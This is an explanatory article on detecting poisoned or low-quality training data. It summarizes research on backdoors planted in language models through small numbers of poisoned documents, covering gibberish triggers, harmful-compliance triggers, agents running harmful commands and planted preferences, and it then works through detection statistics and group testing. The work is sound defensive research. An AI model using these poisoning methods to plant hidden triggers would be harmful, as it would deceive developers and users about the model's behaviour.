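# Detecting poisoned or low-quality training data sources in machine-learning pipelines

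## What counts as a bad data source, and what it means to test for one

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers collect these examples, called training data, wherever they can find enough of them, including from websites, paid contractors, users and public datasets. Some of the data is wrong, much of it is useless, and occasionally someone has planted it to change what the model does. Detecting bad training data means finding those parts, before or after training, with methods that are practical for collections that now run to billions of documents.

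A data source is a group of training examples with a common origin, such as a website, a contributor or a dataset. One source can contain others. For example, an encyclopedia is a source, and so is each of its editors.

### From web crawl to finished model

Olmo 3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text), is a good example to follow because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove pages that came from blocklisted sites, were too short or repetitive, or were not in English, which eliminated 84.6% of the documents. Removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion. Small classifier programs then gave each document a topic and a quality score, which the team used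 to sort the web text into 480 bins. To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and compared them.

The main training began only after that. Pretraining, the long first stage, ran on roughly six trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Shorter stages on selected material and long documents followed. The last stages were fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for getting things right.

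A developer can check data at any of these points. At collection, the developer checks where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it since. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance the US agency wrote with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, recommends keeping a signed log of each dataset's origin and changes, and a hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. A hash exposes tampering in storage but not poison that was already in the file when somebody signed it, so the same guidance also recommends checking a dataset's contents before bringing it in.

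During filtering, a program can score each document. During mixing, the developer can compare models trained with and without a source, and after training, the developer can test the model itself. Fine-tuning data needs a separate audit because instruction data arrives after the web filters have run. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists poisoned instruction data as a separate risk from malicious web documents.

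### Mistaken, low-value and poisoned data

A photograph of a cat labeled "dog" is mistaken data, and enough such mistakes lower a model's overall accuracy. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, reached about 70% accuracy when 20% of the training pictures had random wrong labels. A training method guided by 100 clean pictures raised accuracy to about 91%. Anyone who tracks accuracy would notice a gap of twenty points, although the accuracy figure alone does not identify the wrong labels. The effect of a few dozen mistakes among tens of thousands of pictures would probably be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between training runs.

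Low-value data is redundant or unhelpful rather than wrong. Examples include spam and duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of the Olmo 3 web pool at the stage when the team checked for them. Comparing hashes across the whole collection quickly finds such copies, which no one could detect by reading a single page. Repetition is not always bad, however. Ettinger and colleagues treat a high number of copies as a weak sign of good quality, and after removing duplicates they repeated some of the best documents up to seven times. Low-quality data consists of mistaken and low-value data, and it arises without anyone intending harm.

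Poisoned data consists of training examples that someone planted or altered to change what a model does. Some poisoning is meant to make the model worse overall. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an early case in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. This kind of damage usually shows up in standard performance measures, much as accidental errors in the data do.

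A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a pattern in an image. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic in which the model produced gibberish when it encountered the word "sudo", a computer administration command. A backdoored model is meant to behave normally on all other inputs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to distinguish backdoors, which preserve accuracy on clean inputs, from flipped labels, which degrade performance overall. A test set of 10,000 questions will therefore not reveal a backdoor if none of the questions contains the trigger. NIST also describes targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger and changes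 the model's answer on a small number of chosen inputs, so it is nearly as hard to detect from overall accuracy.

A quality filter can't be relied on to detect poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting comments on web pages and ran the pages through filters like those used to produce Olmo 3's web data. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed every filter, compared with 7.2% when the pages had their original comments. Swapping the comments had no significant effect. The filters removed most of the poisoned pages because they remove most pages, whether poisoned or not.

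A check can establish that an example is wrong or unusual, or that it changes the model's behaviour, but not whether someone put it there on purpose. A wrong label looks the same whether a tired contractor or an attacker added it, so determining intent requires investigating the source.

### Examples, sources and models

Checks can target single examples, sources or the whole model. There are far fewer sources than examples to check. The Olmo 3 pretraining pool held almost ten billion documents but only six broad sources. Sources that broad can be too coarse to judge usefully. Common Crawl supplied 76% of the final mixture, and a finding that "the web" is bad would be useless, so the developer has to divide it into smaller sources by site, topic or date. Even those divisions may not separate bad data from good, because planted comments appear among mostly good pages on sites whose owners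 did nothing wrong.

A stronger argument for testing groups is that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. If 250 documents carry the same backdoor, removing one leaves 249, and the model very likely behaves as before. Checking the documents one at a time would therefore make all 250 look harmless, even though removing the whole group would remove the backdoor.

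By contrast, a check on the finished model can detect a problem however the data entered the pipeline. But it doesn't identify which data caused the problem, and by then the developer has already paid for the training.

### What a test costs

A test here means one check that uses resources, whether reading a document, computing a score, or training a model on part of the data. The resources needed for these three checks differ by many orders of magnitude.

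Reading Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web pages at one minute each would take about 80,000 years of full-time work, so developers read samples. A sample of 1,000 pages will contain examples of any fault that affects one page in twenty, but it has only about a 0.25% chance of containing a fault that affects one page in 400,000.

A score is a number that a program computes for each example, such as the probability that a page is in English, or a picture's distance from the average of its class. Some scores take much longer to compute than others. When Zeng and colleagues timed five scoring methods on CIFAR-10 using one graphics processor, the fastest took 10 seconds and the slowest about 25,000. Three of the five need a model already trained on the suspect data, and that training alone took 5,411 seconds. Slower methods were not reliably better. When the researchers used the scores to pick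 out clean pictures, the slowest method did worse than random choice against two of four kinds of poison.

Training a model is the most direct test and the most expensive. The leave-one-out effect of an item is the change in a model's behaviour when a developer removes that item and retrains. Measuring it for N items takes N + 1 training runs, one with everything and one without each item. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model) took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices. Leaving out each of the 480 web bins in turn would therefore cost about $1.3 billion. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that measuring one example's effect can also require many repetitions, because two training runs on identical data produce somewhat different models.

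Developers can get round this by training submodels, each on a chosen subset of the data, and comparing their behaviour. The Olmo 3 team chose its mixture using submodels with only 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so each submodel took about one two-millionth of the compute of the full pretraining run. Models this small often do no better than chance on the tasks of interest, so the team used a finer measure, how much probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer.

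### Precision, recall and rare targets

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and recall is the share of bad items that the detector flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged items that are good, which equals one minus the precision.

Zeng and colleagues tested human inspection by giving 48 professional data labellers sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each containing 100 poisoned ones. When the poison consisted of wrong labels, labellers caught 91.67% of it but also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. At those rates, a labeller flags about 92 poisoned pictures and 82 clean ones per set, which gives a recall of 92% and a precision of 53%. When the attacker had changed the picture slightly and left the label correct, labellers missed over 86% of the poison, hardly better than flagging at random. The wrong-label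 result comes from only three labellers, and the pictures are tiny, so neither result should be generalized far, but the difference between them is large enough to take seriously.

In that experiment, one picture in ten was bad. Real poison may be far rarer, which changes the arithmetic. Let N be the number of items to check and k the number of bad ones. Suppose N is 100 million documents and k is 250, which *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports was enough to create a backdoor in its experiments. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of bad documents and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

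| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad documents | 248 | 2 | 250 |
| Good documents | about 1,000,000 | about 99,000,000 | 99,999,750 |

Recall is 99%, but precision is about 0.025%, so only about one in every 4,000 flagged documents is bad. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the detector could flag no more than about one in every 400,000 good documents.

People tend to expect too much of a test described as "99% accurate", an error called the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, illustrates this with an example from the security researcher Stefan Axelsson. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it has a 1% false-positive rate, about a hundred healthy people test positive for every sick one. When the study's own detector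 ran on live data, it produced far more false alarms than the researchers had expected.

A poison filter's false-alarm rate can be higher than 1%. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter for image-and-caption data on collections with no planted poison, where every removal is a mistake. The filter removed 5% of the examples in one collection. At that rate, a filter would wrongly remove five million of 100 million documents.

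Running several detectors in a row helps if their errors are independent. A second detector with the same 1% and 99% rates would cut the million false alarms to 10,000 and still flag 245 of the bad documents. But a good document that looks odd tends to trigger more than one detector. In the same clean collection, the *TraceGuard* filter removed 43% of the examples that ranked near the top on at least three of its six measures.

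How much the million false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with flagged documents. Deleting them loses 1% of the data, far less than the 84.6% that Olmo 3's rules discarded, and leaves only two or three bad documents. But if a person has to read each one, or if the developer means to accuse a contributor, a precision of 0.025% is far too low. Some defences can tolerate false alarms but not misses, because they depend on a small reference set that is entirely clean. Zeng and colleagues found that one poisoned picture among 100 in such a set cut one detector's recall from 99.95% to 3.11%.

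### Four families of method

Screening scores each example before or during training, and removes or gives less weight to the ones that look wrong. Tracing starts from something the trained model does and works back to the training examples responsible, usually with an influence estimate, which approximates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Data valuation measures how much each example or source adds to a model's performance. The best-known measure is the Shapley value, an item's average contribution over all the orders in which a developer could add the items. Randomised retraining trains many submodels on random subsets of the data and compares those trained with a source to those trained without it.

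Randomised retraining is related to group testing, which finds a few bad items by testing pools of items instead of each one, because every submodel carries information about many sources at once. The families of methods overlap. For example, an influence estimate can serve as a screening score, as it did in the slowest of the five methods that Zeng and colleagues timed.

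## Training experiments: how much bad data does harm

The arithmetic on rare targets used 250 bad documents among 100 million, but whether 250 is the right number depends on the kind of harm. To test this, researchers add a known amount of bad data to a training set and compare the resulting model with one trained on clean data. They can vary the number of bad documents and their share of the dataset separately. If a fixed number causes the harm, the documents a detector must find become rarer as the dataset grows, whereas if a fixed share causes it, the number of bad documents needed to do harm grows in proportion to the dataset.

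### Backdoors from 250 documents

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker would control some percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by the team behind the "sudo" experiment mentioned earlier, tested whether an attacker needs that many.

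They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using a fixed computing budget efficiently, so the larger models were also trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

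The models were trained to produce gibberish after a trigger. To test for this, the team compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the backdoor did not work. The team tested no numbers between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this behaviour lies somewhere in that range.

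The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of each model's standard dataset this is.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 poisoned documents | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
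| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

If the same amount of poison were enough for Olmo 3's six trillion tokens, one in every 14 million tokens would be poisoned. This extrapolates to a dataset 23 times larger than any in the experiment.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data help to rule this out, because they change the amount of clean text while the model stays the same size. A second experiment varied the share of poisoned data more widely, from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its training and continued training it on this data. This time the backdoor made the model switch language. Its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and their share of the data made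 little difference.

The one exception was that the backdoor needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Real poisoned examples would probably be spread thinly enough across batches for this not to matter.

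Ordinary testing would have missed the Pythia backdoor. On eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, a backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

### Fine-tuning, and what later training removes

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The same researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers fitted a curve in which this number grows roughly as log log N, where N is the size of the dataset. According to that curve, an attacker would need about three more examples after the hundredfold increase in data. The researchers caution that other curves could fit the same points.

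They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, again with a backdoor that made the model switch language. The backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. So although 100 poisoned documents failed in pretraining, 100 is not a safe number in general.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the Pythia models, the effect faded slowly over at least 1,700 more updates, and the speed depended on how the poison had originally been mixed in. The researchers compared only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Teaching the opposite behaviour worked much faster, and about 100 examples cut the success rate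 of a GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor to below 30%. But a developer can write such examples only after guessing what kind of behaviour the attacker planted.

The researchers tested a narrow set of simple backdoors. They did not establish whether more complex behaviour needs more data, or whether a backdoor from pretraining survives all the later training a commercial model goes through.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands, using only clean data for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The poisoned pretraining data was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent run a harmful command. The team gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced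 the command. With poison at 0.1% of pretraining tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts for one kind of trigger and 10.5% for another.

The team then reduced the amount of poisoned data for the harder trigger. In a single series of runs, the attack's success rate fell from 20% of prompts when 0.1% of the data was poisoned to 1.4% at 0.0005%. That lower share was 2,500 documents, so ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish barely worked here. Every run used the same size of dataset, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and the results don't refute the idea that the number needed stays constant across dataset sizes. They do suggest that this number depends heavily on the behaviour, the trigger and later training. Neither experiment shows what happens in the largest commercial models, because the largest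 model either team trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters.

### General quality follows the share

A backdoor is supposed to leave ordinary performance alone. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, looked at ordinary performance itself. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with a known fraction of poisoned tokens, and matched each one with a clean model of the same design and training length. Then they measured both models' perplexity on clean text that neither had seen. Used this way, perplexity shows how badly a model predicts real writing. Let ε be the poisoned fraction and Δ the relative increase in perplexity, so that Δ = 0.05 means the poisoned model is 5% worse. The results approximately followed a power law:

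Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to each model at each stage of training. The exponent a determines how quickly the harm shrinks as a developer removes poisoned data. Removing 99% of it would reduce the harm to a ten-thousandth of its original level if a were 2, to a hundredth if a were 1, and only to a tenth if a were ½.

A smooth model would give an exponent of 2. For example, suppose a model learns a single number, the average of its data, and is scored by squared error. If clean examples average 0, poisoned ones average 10, and a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the model learns 10ε. Its extra error on clean data is (10ε)², or 100ε², so doubling the poisoned fraction quadruples the extra error.

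Halder and colleagues prove that this holds much more generally. The clean model minimises the loss, or average error, on clean data. Adding a little poison to the training data moves the minimum by a distance proportional to ε. Because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises with the square of that distance. In one dimension, if the clean loss has curvature h and the loss on the poisoned data has slope g at the clean model, the model moves by about εg/h and the clean loss rises by about ε²g²/(2h). The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, that it curves upwards in every direction, and that the clean model is at the minimum.

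The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, so at least one assumption must fail in real training. If training stops early, the loss still has a slope, which adds a term proportional to ε. That could explain an exponent of 1 but not a fractional one. Halder and colleagues propose that models have to learn much of what they need from rare examples, while training limits the influence of any extreme example. A looser limit preserves the rare clean examples but lets more poison through, so the best limit depends on the amount of poison. In a simplified model that they solve exactly, this produces fractional exponents whose values depend on the amount of data per parameter. For one setting of that model, the exponent a is 1 when data is ample and ½ when it is scarce.

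The team has not established the assumptions that link that simplified model to real language models. They also report that the exponent started near 1 in both smaller and larger models, then fell in the smaller ones and rose in the larger ones as training continued. They warn that the law may not extend to very small fractions, so it is not a sound basis for calculating the effect of 250 documents in a web-scale dataset.

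The implication for a detector is still quite different, because if the number of bad documents stays fixed while the dataset grows, ε shrinks and so does the damage. To keep the damage below a tolerable level Δ, a developer has to keep ε below (Δ/C)^(1/a). This limit is a share of the data, and it doesn't depend on N unless C or a drifts as N changes.

### A subtle bias that also follows the share

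Even when poisoned data is meant to produce a specific behaviour, its effect sometimes seems to depend on its share of the training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning examples that look like ordinary short answers but together give a model a liking for a chosen person, country or religion. They measured the effect by asking the model for its favourites and counting how often it named the target.

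In one set of runs, Google's Gemma 3 was fine-tuned on different mixtures of poisoned and clean examples. Doubling the poisoned examples from 2,000 to 4,000 made no clear difference when the clean examples also doubled, from 3,000 to 6,000, which kept the share of poison at 40%. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model, one target and two dataset sizes that differed only by a factor of two. The shares of poison were also far higher than in the pretraining experiments.

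The content of the examples mattered too. When all 5,000 examples were poisoned, the model named the target more than half the time or less than a fifth of the time, depending on which prompts the examples answered. A developer therefore could not predict the harm from the share of poisoned data alone, even if that share could be measured. The study's filters flagged less than 6% of these poisoned examples.

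### Planted preferences across five model sizes

Graf and colleagues also planted preferences, but used statements in pretraining data that openly favoured one of two competing companies. They estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen crawled page has about a 0.13% chance of getting the text into the filtered training data. To measure the effect of text that does get in, they added it to the training data directly. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens, and tested which company each model assigned a higher probability in new sentences. Models trained without poison favoured the attacker's preferred company 52% to 55% of the time.

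After pretraining, the team instruction-tuned every model, fine-tuning it on poison-free examples of how to respond to requests. The table gives the results at the 0.1% share, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Effect after pretraining | Effect after instruction tuning | Portion surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
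| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

After pretraining, the effect at this share is almost the same at every model size, but the results at lower shares suggest that the share alone doesn't determine the effect. At 0.001%, the effect rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The larger models trained on more text, so the same share gave the largest about 520,000 poisoned tokens, compared with 26,000 for the smallest.

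A roughly constant number of poisoned tokens explains the results after pretraining better than a constant share of the training data does. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% poison saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens and moved 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% saw about 284,000 and moved 11.1 points. The effects were similar even though the poisoned share differed by a factor of ten. The results at 0.1% are flat, probably because the effect had reached its ceiling. However, Graf and colleagues did not design the runs to separate number from share, and model size varies along with both.

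Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in the larger models. At the 0.001% share, 60% to 66% of the effect survived in the three smallest models and 14% to 21% in the two largest, although these percentages are based on differences of only a few points and could easily be noisy. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite pattern. With their more successful trigger, the finished agents ran the harmful command on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The two teams planted different things, measured them differently and used different later training, so the trends are hard to reconcile. Developers shouldn't rely on instruction tuning to remove the effects of bad pretraining data from a model of any size.

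### What a detector has to find

A plausible explanation for the whole pattern is that the effect of adding clean data depends on whether it teaches the model anything that conflicts with the poison. Clean documents almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of them does little to correct what the model learned about it. Few web pages compare the same two companies, either. General language skill is different, because every clean document helps to teach it. The same may be true of a faint bias spread across ordinary answers, since each clean answer pulls the model back towards its usual behaviour. None of the experiments tests this explanation directly.

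For backdoors and narrow planted claims, a detector should aim to leave no more than a fixed number of bad documents, however large the dataset is. If an attacker plants k documents and any number up to m is harmless, the detector needs a recall of at least 1 − m/k. If m is 100, as in the gibberish experiments, a recall of 60% would defeat an attacker who plants 250 documents. The detector would need 96% against 2,500 documents and 99.6% against 25,000. A larger dataset doesn't change these figures, but it gives the detector more good documents to flag by mistake.

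Preventing a general loss of quality is much easier, because it only requires keeping the share of bad data low. If 5% of documents are bad, a detector with a recall of about 80% and few false alarms reduces the share to about 1%, whatever the size of the dataset. The detector from the earlier example would have a precision of 84% here instead of 0.025%. A developer can also estimate the share by reading a random sample. With 1,000 documents, an estimate of 5% is accurate to about 1.4 percentage points either way, provided that the reader can recognise a bad document. Readers can recognise spam and gibberish, but probably not the kind of poison that Draganov and colleagues studied, where the individual examples look fine and the harm depends on their share of the data.

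## Mathematics: how the number of checks grows with the dataset

### Reading documents at random

The simplest way to look for bad data is to read documents drawn at random. If k of N documents are bad, one draw misses them with probability 1 − k/N, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − k/N)^n. When bad documents are rare, this is very close to e^(−nk/N). To keep the chance of missing them all below d, the developer needs about

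n = (N/k) × ln(1/d)

readings. For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is about 3, so the developer should read about three times N/k documents.

Finding a common fault takes few readings. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), AI agents audited a collection of Slovak web pages and found that 5.32% of it came from a single content farm, an operation that mass-produces junk pages. By the formula, 56 random readings have a 95% chance of including at least one of those pages. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports that adult content, gambling and other pollution made up between 0.5% and 83% of the Chinese text in 11 open datasets. Sampling cut the time to audit a terabyte of text from months to hours. For a fault that affects 0.5% of documents, 600 readings give the same 95% chance of finding an example.

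Poison can be far rarer, such as 250 bad documents among 100 million. N/k is then 400,000, and the developer needs to read 1.2 million documents, which would take about ten years of full-time work at a minute each. If the 250 are among a billion documents, the developer needs to read 12 million, which would take about a century. A random 0.25% sample, one of the sizes the Chinese audit tested, would more likely than not miss all 250.

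Whether the number of readings grows with the dataset therefore depends on the kind of harm. It stays the same for a general loss of quality, which depends on the share of bad data, but grows in proportion to the dataset's size, N, for backdoors.

The counts above are for finding one bad document. To find a given share of the bad documents, a reader must read roughly the same share of the dataset. Reaching the 60% recall that would have defeated the gibberish backdoor means reading 60 million of the 100 million documents, and a 95% chance of finding all 250 bad ones means reading all but about 20,000. The formula also applies only if the reader recognises every bad document on sight. Zeng and colleagues' labellers recognised about one in seven subtly altered pictures, and a reader with that success rate would need seven times as many readings.

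### Reading a few documents from every source

A developer who knows where each document came from can sample every source separately. If at least 10% of a source's documents are bad, 30 random readings will miss them all with probability at most 0.9^30, or about 4.2%. Checking 5,000 sources this way takes 150,000 readings, whether each source holds a thousand documents or a million. In general, auditing S sources takes about (S/q) × ln(1/d) readings, where q is the smallest share of bad documents the developer wants to catch and d is the accepted probability of missing a source with that share.

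When sources are equal in size, reading 30 documents from each takes about as many readings as a random audit. Suppose 100 million documents come from 5,000 sources of 20,000 documents each, and one source is 10% bad. The source audit takes 150,000 readings, and a random audit would need the same number for a 95% chance of finding one of the 2,000 bad documents. The source audit does better when sources differ in size. If a site has 1,000 documents and 100 are bad, its own 30 readings have a 95% chance of finding a bad one, compared with 14% for a random audit of 150,000. After finding a bad document, the developer also knows which source to examine next and can remove the whole source without finding its other bad documents one by one.

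The 95% applies to each source separately. If five sources are bad, the chance of catching all five is only about 80%, and raising it to 95% takes 44 readings per source. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a reader wrongly objects to 1% of good documents, 26% of sources with no bad documents will get at least one objection in 30 readings, or about 1,300 out of 5,000. Requiring two objections cuts this to about 180 but lowers the chance of catching a source with 10% bad documents to about 85%.

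The method fails when bad documents are spread thinly. If 250 of the 5,000 equal sources contain one poisoned document each, reading 30 documents from one of these sources has a 0.15% chance of finding the poisoned one. The whole audit has a 31% chance of finding at least one, the same as a random audit of that size. To have a 95% chance of finding the poisoned document in a particular source, the developer would have to read 19,000 of its 20,000 documents. Planted comments like those Graf and colleagues studied could easily be spread this way. Even if all 250 poisoned documents were in one source, only 1.25% of that source would be bad, well below the 10% that the audit is designed to catch.

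### Testing pools of sources

Reading documents one at a time can't escape these limits, but testing many at once might. In 1943, when the US army was screening recruits for syphilis, the economist Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, so the laboratory tests the men individually only if the result is positive.

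*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) derives the best pool size for finding k bad items among N. Pools of g items need N/g tests in the first round and at most kg in the second, which happens when every bad item is in a different pool. The worst-case total is smallest when g = √(N/k), which gives 2√(Nk) tests. For 5,000 sources with 5 bad ones, pools of about 32 need at most about 316 tests instead of 5,000.

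Binary splitting needs even fewer tests. The developer tests all the sources together and, if the result is positive, tests half of them. If that half tests negative, the other half must contain a bad source. The developer keeps splitting a group known to contain a bad source, which isolates one among 5,000 in at most 13 tests after the first. The developer then sets that source aside and repeats the process until the remaining sources test negative together. Finding five bad sources takes at most 71 tests, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance that there are five.

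No method that relies on yes-or-no tests can do much better. T such tests have at most 2^T possible patterns of results, and each possible set of bad sources needs its own pattern. If k of N sources are bad, the number of possible sets is written (N choose k), so T must be at least log2 (N choose k). For 5 bad sources out of 5,000, there are about 2.6 × 10^16 possible sets and the logarithm is 54.5, so at least 55 tests are needed. Accepting a less certain answer hardly reduces this number, because the probability of naming the set correctly is at most 2^T / (N choose k). With 50 tests, that probability is at most about 4%.

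When k is much smaller than N, this floor is roughly k log2(N/k). Doubling N adds one to the logarithm, which raises the floor by about k tests. Aldridge and colleagues describe a version of binary splitting that first divides the items into k groups and exceeds the floor by at most a small multiple of k tests.

| Method, with 5 bad sources | 5,000 sources | 10,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| One source at a time | 5,000 | 10,000 |
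| Dorfman's pools | 316 | 447 |
| Repeated binary splitting | 71 | 76 |
| Floor | 55 | 60 |

By the same arithmetic, finding 250 bad documents among 100 million takes at least about 5,000 tests, and the minimum rises to only about 5,800 for a billion. This growth is unusually slow. Computing exact Shapley values, by contrast, requires a result for every subset of the items, so each new item doubles the work.

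### Fixed pools and tolerated mistakes

Binary splitting is adaptive, meaning the developer chooses each test after seeing earlier results. If each test took 56 days, as Olmo 3's training run did, 55 tests in sequence would take more than eight years. A fixed design sets all the pools in advance, so the tests can run at the same time.

Random pools work well for this. Suppose the developer puts each of the 5,000 sources into each pool with probability one in six. Any source that appears in a negative pool must be good, so the developer can rule it out as a suspect. With 5 bad sources, a given test rules out a given good source with probability (1/6) × (5/6)^5, or 6.7%. After 100 tests, about five good sources remain suspects along with the five bad ones. Testing those ten separately identifies the bad sources, for a total of about 110 tests in two rounds. To finish in a single round, the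 developer needs about 170 pools, which bring the expected number of wrongly suspected sources below 0.05.

If the tests are perfect, elimination flags every bad source, though it can also flag good ones. A stricter rule flags a source only if it is the only suspect left in a positive pool. This rule never flags a good source but can miss bad ones. Elimination suits a developer building a clean reference set, while the stricter rule suits one who plans to confront a contributor.

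Researchers compare designs by their rate, which is the floor divided by the number of tests used. A rate of 1 means a design meets the floor, and a rate of 0.5 means it needs twice as many tests. The table gives the known rates, taken from the survey by Aldridge and colleagues and from *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees* (McMorrow and Scarlett, 2025). These rates describe how designs perform as N grows and k grows more slowly, as N^θ. For 5 bad items in 5,000, θ is about 0.19, and for 250 in 100 million it is about 0.30.

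| When the developer chooses the tests | Mistakes allowed | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | None | 1 |
| In two rounds | A tiny chance of any mistake | 1 |
| All in advance | None, whichever items are bad | 0 |
| All in advance | A tiny chance of any mistake | 1 for θ up to 0.409, then falling towards 0 |
| All in advance | A small share of misses and false accusations | 1 |
| All in advance | A small share of misses only | 1 |
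| All in advance | A small share of false accusations only | 1 for θ up to 0.409, then falling to 0.693 |

A rate of 0 means that the number of tests grows faster than the floor, not that the task is impossible. A fixed design that is certain to work for every possible set of k bad items needs at least about k²/2 tests, as long as that is less than N. For 250 bad documents this is over 31,000, compared with a floor of 5,000. The extra tests protect against an attacker who has seen the pools and placed the poison to defeat them. Drawing the pools at random after collecting the data prevents this with far fewer tests, because the attacker can't plan around pools that don't exist yet.

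If the developer can tolerate missing a share γ of the bad items, the number of tests falls only by that share, to about (1 − γ)k log2(N/k). Missing 100 of 250 poisoned documents would reduce the number of tests from about 4,700 to 2,800. One way to do this is to leave a random 40% of the documents untested. Spreading too few tests over all the documents is much worse. Aldridge and colleagues describe an all-or-nothing result for random pools, in which slightly more than k log2(N/k) tests identify nearly all the bad items and slightly fewer identify almost none.

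These rates are limits for very large N, and some of the methods that reach them take too long to run. The running time of McMorrow and Scarlett's method for avoiding all false accusations at a rate of 1 grows exponentially. For a project with a few thousand sources, guarantees for practical decoding rules at finite sizes are more useful. *A Probably Approximately Correct Analysis of Group Testing Algorithms* (Bharadwaja H. and Murthy, 2024) derives such guarantees for three rules, including the two described above, and lets the user set the tolerated error and the confidence separately.

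### Whether a training run works like a blood test

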